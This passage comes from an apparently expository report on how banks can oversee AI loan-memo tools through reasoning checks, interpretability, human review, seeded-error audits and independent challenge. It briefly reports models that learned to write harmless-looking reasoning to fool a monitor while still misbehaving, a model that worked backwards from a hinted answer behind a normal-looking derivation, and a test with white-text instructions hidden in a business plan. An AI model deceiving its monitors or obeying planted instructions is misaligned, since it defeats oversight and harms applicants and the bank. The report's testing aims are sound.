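Barez and colleagues argue that written reasoning explains a model's answer only if the answer depends on the written steps, the text includes every critical factor and the logic is sound. They think language models have difficulty meeting these conditions because a model performs many calculations in parallel, several of which can lead to the same answer, while a text presents one line of argument. If researchers delete a written step, the model may still reach the same answer through other calculations.

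Zaman and Srivastava (2025) respond to an earlier version of this argument in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* They argue that cue tests wrongly count incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. They sampled three small models repeatedly on the same questions. When the cue was a professor's opinion, one model had close to a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50%. Extra attempts made little difference when the cue was in metadata or was a visual mark.

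They also took reasoning that had failed the cue test and replaced it with three dots. In many settings, this changed more than 20% of the answers, so some of the reasoning had mattered even though it left out the cue. Similarly, the 38 memos that don't mention the broker may contain reasons that affected the model's answer. But the officer gets only one memo per file, and a factor that would appear in one of 16 versions doesn't help an officer who is reading a different one.

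Written reasoning is strongest as evidence when the model can't do the task without it. The steps are then part of the calculation, and Barez and colleagues accept that they can be useful for monitoring. If a model has to work out the joinery's repayments, remove one-off costs and compare the results over five years, a mistake in the text is likely to carry through to the answer. But the model may not need written steps to form a general impression that a firm looks weak.

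Where the supplier allows it, a bank can turn the reasoning off and see how many recommendations change. If almost none do, the model probably didn't need the written steps, although they may still have contributed. Even when the model does need the steps, they may leave out something else that influenced the recommendation. For example, the model might need its repayment calculation, while a broker's remark that the steps don't mention determines how cautiously it treats the result.

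A bank can therefore use the reasoning to find things to test. If it gives 14,000 euros as the joinery's normal profit, someone can correct that assumption and run the file again. If it doesn't mention the broker, the bank still doesn't know whether the email mattered. The bank should also be careful about training a model to produce reasoning that reviewers like. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which models rewarded for reasoning that satisfied a monitor learned to write harmless-looking text while continuing to misbehave.

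Loan officers may also invent reasons after the fact. But Barez and colleagues argue that people in critical jobs can be cross-examined against documents, and that researchers may inspect the inside of a model in ways that would be unacceptable with a person. Such inspection is possible only for those with access to the model's internals.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability methods examine activations, the numbers a model computes while producing its answer. With activation patching, a researcher could run the model on the joinery's file with and without the broker's remark, copy some activations from one run into the other, and see whether the recommendation changes. If it does, that part of the model helps to carry the remark's effect on the recommendation, whatever reason the memo states.

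Such methods can reveal things that the written reasoning doesn't show. Barez and colleagues describe a model that received a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. It wrote what looked like a normal derivation, but an analysis of its internal calculations showed that it had started from 4 and worked backwards, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 to fit.

The most detailed methods need a lot of computing power and are hard to apply to the largest models. Most of them also analyse one token at a time, while an argument about a loan runs over many sentences. A method that needs less computing power is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect a concept in the activations. A probe might show that the activations represent the broker's doubt, but not that the doubt affected the recommendation. A newer method, the natural language autoencoder, puts activations into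 words and is scored on how accurately the activations can be reconstructed from the words. The title of *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) suggests that a description can pass that test without explaining the answer.

All of these methods require access to the activations, and patching also requires the ability to change them. The supplier of a closed model normally returns only text, so a bank that rents one can't run these tests itself. The bank could run them on an open-weight model, but the results wouldn't necessarily apply to the closed model that writes its memos. It could also ask the supplier to test the rented model on a set of loan files, but it would have little way to check the results.

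## Human review before the decision is taken

In case review, a person examines an AI output before it informs a decision. This review is usually the bank's last chance to correct a mistake before it affects the customer. A loan officer can't see inside the language model, but can open the joinery's accounts, find the note about the move and send the memo back before the bank refuses the loan. In experiments, people miss a large share of the errors in AI output, and the share depends on the kind of error and on what they have to check the output against.

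### What a reviewer needs

The officer needs the whole file as well as the memo, and with an agent even that may not be enough. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), people can't reliably catch an agent's errors by reading its outputs, so they have to follow its work while it runs. The officer should also know the tool's common errors, such as treating a one-off cost as permanent.

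Officers need time to check a memo against 80 pages of documents, and they need to be able to disagree with it without penalty. If they must write a justification for overriding the memo but not for accepting it, or if their manager counts overrides against them, they will learn to accept it. They also need the power to stop the action, which they don't have if the system sends the refusal letter overnight and they review the case the next morning.

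An officer without any of this can still click "approve". Automation bias makes such routine approval more likely, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes case-by-case approval as degrading into rubber-stamping when too many cases arrive. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents in drug development, adds two other causes, incomplete information and badly placed approval steps. It treats human review as a control that organisations must test like any other, which seems right for banks too.

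### Professionals who reviewed AI advice

Some of the best evidence that people can improve on a machine's credit recommendation comes from outside banking. In the slider trial by Costello and colleagues, some suppliers could use a slider to adjust the machine's credit limits. Over two months, late payments to these suppliers fell by 13% more than late payments to the others. Nearly all of the gain came from customers that were private firms without social media accounts, about which the machine probably had the least information. The slider made no detectable difference for listed companies or private firms on social media.

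Where several suppliers competed for the same customer, payment got worse with the slider. Firms with the slider also had a larger rise in orders, so they may have knowingly accepted more risk to win sales. *Machine plus man*, the published version (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020), reports lower credit risk overall and stronger effects in competitive markets, so the result on competition is best treated as unsettled. The trial compared more discretion with less and didn't test people against the machine.

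An experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had less encouraging results. The banking and human resources professionals who took part followed an AI that favoured men and Germans as readily as a neutral one, even though the researchers had warned them that relying on the biased AI could lead them to discriminate. The participants' own preferences about gender and nationality affected their choices just as much with an AI as without one.

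Most participants would have earned more by following either AI every time, but those with an AI earned no more than those without one. Participants with an AI often overrode it, apparently in the wrong cases. The AIs had an advantage because the researchers had trained them on data from the same pool of applicants. In later interviews and workshops, 13 participants asked for guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

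*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which loan evaluators and an algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone. Tian Lu told ASU News that the algorithm was already highly accurate and that the gain came from correcting a fairly small number of mistakes. When evaluators could see the algorithm's rationale, they disagreed with it about as often as before but chose better which decisions to dispute, because they could spot contradictions among the factors it highlighted. Wrongful rejections fell without a significant rise in risky approvals. However, too much disagreement made decisions worse.

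In a microloan experiment, Lu and Zhang (*1 + 1 > 2?*) also found that evaluators made significantly better decisions when they had both an explanation and a large amount of information about the applicant. An explanation is probably more useful to evaluators who can compare it with other information.

### When an explanation helps

A language model's fluent explanation can persuade people whether or not it is right. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this on school-leavers, using university-entrance problems in maths, physics and chemistry that were too hard for most of them. Each participant judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five kinds of explanation.

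| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

(The last column is calculated from the paper's reported precision and recall.) Seeing the argument for the answer made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones. Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. That conclusion is too strong for their data. People who saw the full reasoning were right just as often overall (60.4%) as those who saw the arguments for and against. Each group also made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a six-point gap there could easily be chance.

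Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that the effect depended on the task. They gave 80 people ten logic questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test, along with an AI's answers, four of which were wrong. When the AI was wrong, people who saw only its answer rejected it and found the right one 27.5% of the time. With the AI's explanation, they did so 47.5% of the time, and their acceptance of its correct answers rose from 62.5% to 89.2%.

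Explanations did not help in this way on visual puzzles. In one study, 27 people saw an AI's answer and then an explanation, which raised their confidence but not their accuracy. In a larger study with similar puzzles, people who read a language model's explanation recovered from only 16.2% of its errors.

A likely reason is that readers can check a verbal argument against a question printed beside it, but a description of a visual pattern is harder to check. A loan memo is also a verbal argument, so an explanation may help loan officers too. However, an LSAT question fits in a paragraph, while the joinery's file runs to 80 pages, so the explanation may help only officers who open the file.

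Reviewers also often miss what an explanation leaves out. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 online workers one AI judgement about a moral situation, with its reasoning, and asked whether the reasoning contained an error. The workers reported an error in 69% of explanations with a planted contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but only 39% of those with an important step removed. They also reported errors in 15.5% of sound explanations. A confident tone lowered detection without changing how much people said they trusted the system. If loan officers are similar, they would be more likely to notice an invented missed payment than the absence of the clinic contract.

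### Ways to organise a review

The bank could ask officers to record their own judgement before they see the recommendation, which it may also want to do to estimate the memo's influence. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) summarises earlier research in which making people think first reduced their reliance on wrong advice but didn't make their reliance more appropriate overall.

The study of 27 people by Cohen and colleagues suggests why. Participants answered each puzzle before they saw the AI's answer, and the more confident they were, the less willing they were to switch to it. Their accuracy rose from 37% to about 50%, although they knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, so they must have rejected many of its correct answers.

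Recording a provisional decision added only seconds in the Colombian lending trial, but the committees in that trial were going to discuss the file anyway. An officer who now starts with the memo would have to read the accounts first, which might take 15 minutes.

Another option is to check each claim in the memo against its source. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which sources and visible inconsistencies made people rely less on wrong answers, while explanations made them rely more on right and wrong answers alike. But in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made mistakes without any visible failure. They were often highly confident while missing these mistakes, because they ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed them. For the joinery, it would be more useful to check whether 14,000 euros is the firm's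 normal profit than to run a generic check that the figure appears in the accounts.

If a memo makes 20 claims and each takes 30 seconds to check, the officer needs ten minutes. Better software may shorten this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster. It also made them more confident but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Checking claims still wouldn't reveal the missing contract, because the memo makes no claim about it. The officer would also have to check whether the memo deals with each document on the list.

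A written counter-argument could catch both problems. Someone arguing against the joinery's refusal would look for reasons to approve, the most obvious being the move and the clinic contract. The closest evidence is the for-and-against result from Palod and colleagues, but in that study a language model wrote both sides and people only read them. A model can write a counter-argument in seconds, though it may misread the same note again. An officer might take five or ten minutes, and after a few weeks might start pasting in the same sentence every time.

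None of these experiments compared one reviewer with two. If each reviewer catches 65% of errors and they work independently, two should catch 1 − 0.35², or about 88%. In practice they will probably miss many of the same errors. Suppose that half of all errors are wrong figures, which each reviewer catches 90% of the time, and half are omissions, which each catches 40% of the time. One reviewer catches 65% overall, but two catch only about 82%, and they still miss more than a third of the omissions. The second reviewer also shouldn't see the first one's verdict, because it may influence their own.

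A second review doubles the reviewing time for a file, so banks will want to reserve it for serious cases. If one file in ten gets a second review, total reviewing time rises by about 10%, or more if serious cases take longer.

### Measuring what reviewers catch

A bank can measure how well its review works by planting known mistakes, called seeded errors, in AI outputs. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a paper about AI judgement in science, sets out a procedure that a bank could adapt. Someone first works out the right answer independently and keeps a verified version, in this case a memo that treats 62,000 euros as the joinery's normal profit. They then change one thing, so that the memo uses 14,000 euros instead.

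The procedure also compares neutral instructions with an explicit request to audit. If reviewers catch far more errors when the bank tells them to look, they have the skill but don't normally use it, and more training in reading accounts is unlikely to fix that.

Suppose that a bank plants 40 errors over a quarter and its reviewers catch 26, or 65%. With so few errors, chance could have moved the result a long way. A 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion from a small sample, is

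(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With 40 seeded errors and a catch rate of 65%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 78%. The bank therefore can't tell whether its reviewers catch half of such errors or more than three quarters. It would need about 350 seeded errors to estimate the rate to within five percentage points either way.

Even a small test can reveal a large difference between kinds of error. Suppose 20 of the 40 errors were wrong figures, of which reviewers caught 18, and the other 20 were omissions, of which they caught 8. The ranges for the catch rates would be 70–97% and 22–61%, so the bank could work on omissions first. It should also count how often reviewers send back sound memos, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 40 errors.

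The override rate can't replace this test. These two invented banks have the same one:

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong memos per 1,000 | 20 | 180 |
| Share that reviewers catch | 90% | 10% |
| Overrides | 18 | 18 |
| Wrong memos that get through | 2 | 162 |

Bank A and Bank B both report that officers override 1.8% of recommendations. Bank A has a good model and careful reviewers, while Bank B has a poor model and reviewers who hardly check its recommendations. If 40 errors were deliberately inserted into the recommendations, Bank A's reviewers would catch about 36 and Bank B's about four.

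Once a bank knows its catch rate, it can estimate how many real errors got through. If reviewers catch 65% of errors and corrected 39, there were about 60 in total, so they missed about 21. The ends of the interval give a range of 11 to 40 missed errors. This estimate assumes that seeded errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. A bank that plants only obvious mistakes will overestimate its catch rate and underestimate how many errors its reviewers missed.

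Nobody should lose a loan because the bank was testing an officer. Banks could follow the model of airport security, where X-ray machines can show screeners artificial images of threats during normal work. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, explain that a message tells the screener whether they caught or missed the image. In a bank, the software could reveal the test as soon as the officer submits a decision, discard that decision, show the real memo and ask for a new decision. Until then, it would have to block every letter, payment, account freeze and report to the authorities for that case.

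Someone outside the lending team should keep the list of seeded errors and check every day that the software has withdrawn each one. The decision record has to label the false memo as a test, and the bank should exclude the memo from any model training data. Using copies of closed files under invented names is safer still, although officers may recognise the files.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a similar measure for AI developers, the share of seeded flaws that both automatic monitors and people miss. It reports that outside testers have planted failures to test AI monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but that nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers behind them.

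### Workload, training and skill

A catch rate measured in a quiet week may not hold in a busy one. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for airport security, notes that people's performance often falls within 30 minutes when they watch for rare targets. One study of airport screeners found a drop after ten minutes when the workload was high. Fraud and money-laundering teams also look for rare cases, but they can usually pause between alerts, so their attention may last longer. A bank could plot its catch rate by hour of shift and by number of files.

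Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* sets out a formal model in which people have less reason to stay attentive as the AI improves, so a person and a very good AI together may do worse than a person and a weaker one. Regularly seeding errors might help by giving reviewers more mistakes to find.

Systems with nearly the same accuracy can also need very different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach a 76% reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%. For a bank handling 1,000 files a month, that is a difference of about 96 reviews.

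Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) report in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* that earlier attempts to teach people where language models fail didn't fully succeed. They find that the failures do follow patterns, and that training could work if automatic methods got better at finding them. A bank can start by teaching reviewers about the errors in its own files. It can also teach them to read the case carefully before turning to the model's answer. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), people who rarely accepted planted misinformation tended to read the task carefully first, while those who often accepted it kept going back to the model's answers.

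Officers who only review memos may slowly lose the ability to assess a firm without one. The trial by Costello and colleagues was too short to show this, with only two months of results after the slider's first month. A bank could check for it by having each officer assess a few closed files every month without AI and tracking whether accuracy falls over the years.

### Whether review makes accurate systems worse

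If an AI is more accurate than the officers who check it, review may just add mistakes, bias and delay. *Rise of the Machines* reports a randomised experiment in car lending in which algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriting. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans and much worse on risky, complex ones. This result counts against banks' common practice of automating the simple loans and sending the hard ones to a person.

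But the experiment compared the algorithm with human underwriting, and a person who reviews an algorithm's recommendation has more information than an underwriter working alone. Wang and colleagues found that evaluators and an algorithm did better together than either did alone. Review can evidently improve an accurate system's results or worsen them, depending on what reviewers see. On the LSAT questions, the AI alone got 60% right. People who saw explanations got 72.5%, but those who saw only the AI's answers got 48.5%, so they would have done better to accept every answer.

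Officers' incentives probably matter too. In *Rise of the Machines*, the human underwriters' disadvantage was larger where their interests were more likely to conflict with the lender's. Chen and colleagues also find that loan officers add less profit when they have such conflicts. An officer whose bonus depends on the number of loans is a poor check on an AI that recommends approval.

A bank can test its own officers by storing what the AI alone would have decided and comparing it with how the loans turned out. This works for firms that officers approved and the AI would have refused. When officers refuse a firm that the AI would have approved, there is no loan, so the bank cannot find out whether the firm would have repaid it.

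Gaudeul and colleagues show that the concern about bias is justified. They recommend clear rules for overriding the model and regular checks on AI-assisted decisions. Removing the officer would remove only the officer's bias, and any bias in the model would then reach every customer.

Human review may also have benefits that accuracy figures don't capture. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), a study with a large European savings bank, found that giving a banker the final say over AI investment advice didn't reduce its quality. Customers were more likely to follow the advice when a banker was involved, and they were better off as a result. Their trust in the banker would harm them if the advice were bad and the banker had signed it without reviewing it.

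An applicant for a five-year loan of 150,000 euros can easily wait ten minutes for a human review, but a customer paying by card at a till can't. For card payments, the bank has to let the system act alone, then review a sample of blocked payments afterwards and give customers a quick way to reach someone who can lift the block.

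## Independent challenge of the system

In independent challenge, competent people who did not build the memo tool test whether the bank should use it at all, for which loans and within what limits. The term for this in US guidance of 2011 was "effective challenge". A loan officer who reviews the joinery's memo decides only whether that memo is right.

Officers can't challenge the system as a whole from their own files. If 3% of memos contain a serious error and an officer handles five memos a week, the officer will see about eight of these errors in a year. Even an officer who catches five of them may not notice that three came from the same misreading of one-off costs.

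### Competence, independence and power

The challengers have to understand both lending and language models. Suppose a validator who has only worked with scoring models checks 200 memos, finds that every figure matches the accounts, and passes the tool. This check can't detect a misread one-off cost like the one in the joinery's memo. A lending expert would look for such misreadings, but one who knows little about language models might run each file only once, unaware that the next run could give a different recommendation.

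The people who challenge the system have to be independent of those who built it. Builders know the tool best, but they tend to test it on the kinds of file they had in mind when they wrote its instructions, and if their bonus depends on the launch date, they have a reason to call an error minor. *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives this job to a bank's second line of defence, which reviews the developers' test results and runs its own tests. Outside consultants aren't automatically independent, especially if they hope to sell the bank the next version.

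Challengers who lack the power to force changes can only report problems. If they found that one in five of a tool's memos about start-ups was wrong, the head of lending could still launch the tool on schedule, and the challengers might report the same problem a year later. To prevent this, the bank can let challengers block a launch or restrict a tool's use, and require that any decision to overrule them be made in writing by someone senior to both sides.

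### Testing the memo tool

In this invented challenge, the head of lending claims that the memo tool saves officers 25 minutes a file and only gives advice. The challenger turns this into claims that a test could disprove, for example that at most 2% of memos contain an error that could change the decision. The challenger should set the 2% limit before seeing any results, because 3% can look tolerable once a launch date is near. The claim about advice needs evidence too. If a trial shows that the tool's recommendations raise refusals by 20 percentage points, the tool influences officers more than "advice only" suggests, even if the bank's rule treats its output as advice.

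Next, the challenger looks for a simpler method that would do the same job. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest comparing a model that writes summaries with one that only copies out the important sentences. The bank could also compare the memo with a one-page form that software fills in with the firm's profit, debts and one-off costs. Suppose the memo omits an important fact in 7 of 200 files and the form does so in 9. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the bank would need another reason to prefer the memo, such as the time it saves.

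The test needs two sets of files. The challenger draws 300 at random from last year's applications and picks another 100 difficult ones, such as start-ups, seasonal firms, poor scans and accounts with large one-off items. Two experienced lenders write down how each file should be read before they see the memo. They find serious errors in 9 of the random files (3%) and 25 of the difficult ones (25%). Pooling the two sets would give an error rate of 8.5%, which describes neither the bank's normal business nor its hard cases. Even with no errors in 300 random files, the true rate could be as high as 1%.

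Small changes in wording can alter a model's answer. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, gave a small Gemini model a borrower with an income of 60,000 euros, debt payments of 24,000 and no missed payments. The instructions defined payments between 30% and 50% of income as medium risk, so the right answer was medium. They worded the question five ways and asked each version 100 times at three temperature settings. The answers depended strongly on the wording, and the wrong ones classed the borrower as high risk. Telling the model to review the ratio did not reliably help.

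With one of the five wordings, some answers began with "High risk" and then corrected themselves. Garcia-Lorite and Merino measured a 100% success rate for that wording when they counted the whole answer, but a lower rate when they counted only the first verdict. A bank whose software reads only the first line would record the mistaken verdict.

They measure such shifts with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the changes in each answer's share:

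D = ½ Σ |p_i − q_i|

According to the joinery record, the bank asked for a "cautious" assessment. Suppose that, over 100 runs on one file, the tool recommends approval 50 times, referral 20 times and refusal 30 times. Without the word "cautious", the counts are 70, 20 and 10. The distance between the two sets of results is ½ (0.20 + 0 + 0.20), or 0.20, so the word accounts for about a fifth of the answers. The challenger can also test the effect of synonyms, spelling mistakes and the order of the retrieved policy passages, as Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest.

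An acceptable average can hide poor results for some applicants. In one pair of loan applications from Arcuschin and colleagues, a dental hygienist with a credit score of 584 asked for $3,064. The model refused the loan because the score was too low when the application was full of grammatical errors, but approved it on the same finances when the English was flawless. The memo tool's challenger should therefore compare results by the quality of the writing as well as by trade, size and age of firm. The random sample is too small for these comparisons. If it includes 30 start-ups and two of their memos are wrong, the true error rate for start-ups could be from 2% to 21%, so the challenger has to draw more start-up files.

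The challenger then sorts the errors by cause. If five of the nine errors in the random sample treat a one-off cost as permanent, one change might prevent most of them. The challenger also tries to make the tool fail. For example, an applicant could hide an instruction in a business plan, in white text on a white page, telling the model to recommend approval, and the challenger can test whether the model obeys it. The challenger can also test whether the memo's stated reasons match what drove its recommendation.

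### Loans the bank refused

Loan outcomes can only partly test a tool's recommendations, because a refused applicant has no loan to repay. Suppose the tool recommended refusal on 300 files. Officers approved 60 of them anyway, and 9 of those 60 firms (15%) defaulted. Nobody knows how many of the other 240 would have defaulted. The default rate across all 300 would have been 3% if all of the 240 had repaid and 83% if none had. Applying the 15% to all 300 would probably underestimate the default rate, because officers presumably approved the firms that looked best.

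This means validation can detect wrong approvals, which show up as defaults, but not wrong refusals, such as the joinery's. A tool that becomes more cautious will therefore seem to improve, because the bank sees fewer bad loans but doesn't see the good customers it lost. In Han's tests of four Claude Opus releases, every verdict that changed became more cautious, so a supplier's model update could be enough to cause this.

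Lenders use reject inference to estimate how refused applicants would have behaved if approved. A common approach assumes that they would have behaved like approved applicants with the same score. That assumption is weakest when an officer refused someone because of information the score didn't include.

Better evidence comes from approving, at random, a few firms that the bank would otherwise have narrowly refused. A bank that lends 20,000 euros to each of 50 such firms would lose about 75,000 euros, before counting interest from the others, if 15% default and it recovers half of what they owe. With loans the size of the joinery's, the loss would be about 560,000 euros, which few banks would accept. The results also cover only firms that were narrowly refused, since no bank should lend to a firm that clearly can't repay.

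Looking up what happened to refused firms is much cheaper. If the joinery's next accounts show a profit of 60,000 euros, the memo was wrong about the cost of the move, but this doesn't prove that the firm would have repaid the loan. Credit bureau records may also show how a refused firm repaid another lender.

Repayment records at other banks are less useful for checking a bank's refusals if lenders' models all reject the same firms. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulated a job market in which 20 employers each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been unrelated. If credit models agree as much as these did, some refused firms will have no repayment record at any bank.

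### Limits on use, and a reply to every finding

The challenger can approve the tool for some loans and not others, and the business owner has to answer each finding in writing. For the memo tool, the record might look like this:

| Finding | Reply from the head of lending | Challenger's decision |
|---|---|---|
| The memo treats one-off costs as permanent | Accepts; will change the instructions | No launch until a retest on 100 files with one-off costs |
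| One in five memos about start-ups is wrong | Disagrees; officers will catch the errors | Rejects the reply, because officers caught only 65% of seeded errors; bars the tool for firms under two years old |
| On small loans, the form does as well as the memo | Accepts; will use the form below 25,000 euros | Closed |

The second reply shows why the bank should keep the whole exchange. If the head of lending appeals and wins, and the tool later misjudges a start-up, an auditor can see from the record who knew about the problem and who accepted it.

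A retest should measure how much a fix helped. Garcia-Lorite and Merino use the relative reduction in unwanted results:

reduction = 1 − (rate with the fix / rate without it)

If the new instructions cut misread one-off costs from 20 to 8 in 100 files, errors of this kind fall by 60%. But a fix can make results worse. The model may now treat ordinary repairs as exceptional and recommend loans that the firm can't afford, so the retest should include files without one-off costs.

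### When to challenge the system again

An approval covers the system that the challenger tested. Bhattacharyya and colleagues want a bank to test the implementation again after any change to the model, its data source or the environment in which it runs. For the memo tool, these changes should trigger a new challenge:

| Change | Possible effect | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | More cautious verdicts | The full set of test files, on both versions |
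| Changed instructions | One word shifts recommendations | The same files, with repeated runs |
| New document source | The tool retrieves the wrong policy or a misleading email | Files that draw on the new source |
| Drift, a gradual change in the files or the answers | More firms have unusual accounts after a recession | A fresh random sample |
| New use | Officers paste the memo into refusal letters | The purpose and limits, from the beginning |

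New uses of the system are the easiest to miss because they don't require a software change. For example, the bank may have tested the memo only as advice to an officer, then started using it to explain decisions to customers.

Suppliers may update models too often for the bank to carry out a full challenge each time. The bank can instead keep a set of, say, 200 files with known answers, test the system on them after every change, and begin a full challenge only if the results cross a limit. It should hide some of these files from the builders, who might otherwise adjust the instructions just to get those files right. *Generative AI in Financial Institution* (2025) also recommends revalidating at regular intervals, which would catch changes nobody reported.

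Garcia-Lorite and Merino suggest storing the original spread of answers and comparing each later spread with either the original or the previous period's. Comparing only with the previous month can miss slow drift. If the spread moves three percentage points further from the original each month and the alarm is set at ten, the monthly comparison never triggers it, but the comparison with the original triggers it in the fourth month. An alarm set at five points would go off too often, because two sets of 100 runs on an unchanged model can easily differ by that much.

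### Language models as checkers

People can't recheck every memo, so a bank may use a second language model to look for the first one's mistakes. Suppose the first model errs on 100 of 1,000 memos. A checker that errs independently 10% of the time would miss 10 of them, but one that shares 60% of the first model's errors would miss 60. Both checkers would also wrongly flag 90 of the 900 sound memos.

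| | Independent checker | Checker that shares 60% of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong memos flagged | 90 | 40 |
| Sound memos flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Total flagged | 180 | 130 |
| Wrong memos among those that pass | 10 of 820 (1.2%) | 60 of 870 (6.9%) |

A bank that looked only at the number of flags might prefer the worse checker, because it creates less work. To find out which checker is better, people have to examine some of the memos that passed. In a random sample of 100 of those memos, they should expect about one error with the independent checker and about seven with the other.

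In experiments, language models do share many errors. Kim and colleagues looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. (This 60% is agreement on questions that both models got wrong, so it can't be used as the share of errors a checker would miss.)

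Buying the checker from a different supplier may help only slightly. After allowing for other features, models from the same developer agreed more often than models from different developers, by about two percentage points on the first leaderboard and seven on the second. More accurate models agreed more on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others. The grading models overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they marked shared mistakes as correct. They underrated models that were more accurate.

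Different models tend to make similar errors in other subjects too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

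None of these tests used loan memos, and a checker that can read the joinery's accounts may do better than a model that answers from memory. The bank could instead have the checker list every one-off cost in the accounts without seeing the memo, then use ordinary software to compare the list with the memo. Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe another method, in which a model writes several versions and inconsistencies between them count as a warning. This could expose an invented missed payment that appears in one of five versions, but not a misreading that the model repeats every time.

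Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating error rates for each pair of model and judge against known answers. A bank can do this with a sample that people have checked, then correct the checker's count:

true error rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

The checker that shares errors with the first model flags 13% of memos, catches 40% of the wrong ones and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. The formula gives (0.13 − 0.10) / (0.40 − 0.10), or 10%, which is the first model's true error rate. The bank can use this to work out how many memos are wrong but not which ones, and it has to measure the checker's catch and false-flag rates again when either model changes.

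### Systems the bank buys

McKenzie (2026) argues in *Banks are outsourcing their AI strategies to their vendors* that banks are becoming accountable for decision systems they did not design and have no real insight into. Banks can still test much of a system from outside. Challenging the memo tool requires mainly files and answers, and Garcia-Lorite and Merino's method works on models that a bank can reach only through a supplier's interface. These tests don't let the bank inspect the training data or any hidden instructions the supplier adds, and the repeated runs cost money.

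The contract can fill some of these gaps. It should require the supplier to give notice of each new version, perhaps 60 days ahead, and to keep the old version available so that the bank can run both on its standing files. The bank should be able to export complete logs, including instructions and retrieved passages, and keep them after the contract ends. Audit access should cover the supplier's test results and incident reports. If the supplier rents its model from another company, the contract should require the supplier to pass on that company's change notices.

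Ordinary vendor checks cover only part of what independent challenge requires. *Update On Managing Risk Related To Third-Party Service Providers* (Landrum, 2025) describes guidance from New York's financial regulator that suggests asking whether a supplier keeps audit trails and gives its staff traceable accounts. The guidance is about cybersecurity, so these logs might show who accessed the system but not what the model received.

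On 11 September 2026, four US agencies that supervise banks and credit unions proposed new guidance on suppliers. According to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), banks would remain liable for what suppliers do when performing regulated banking activities, but the proposal drops the 2023 guidance's lists of factors to consider in contract negotiations and monitoring. A bank that wants audit access would have one less official list to cite when negotiating with a reluctant supplier.

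The proposal asks for closer oversight of "higher-risk" relationships. National Law Review's *Banking Agencies Propose to Replace the 2023 Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) describes these as relationships where a disruption, attack, breach or other unusual event could cause, and is materially likely to cause, serious harm or a more than trivial violation of law. This test fits an outage better than a memo tool that runs normally but misreads one file in 30, so a bank that relied on it alone could put the tool in too low a risk tier. Under the proposal, a supplier's use of subcontractors also doesn't by itself create a separate relationship with the bank, so the contract's clause on passing notices along matters more.

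Banks could accept some risks they can't remove, including when they lack the bargaining power to get better terms, according to National Law Review's *Proposed Interagency Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). This is realistic for a small bank dealing with a large AI company, but the joinery's owner would bear part of the risk the bank accepted.

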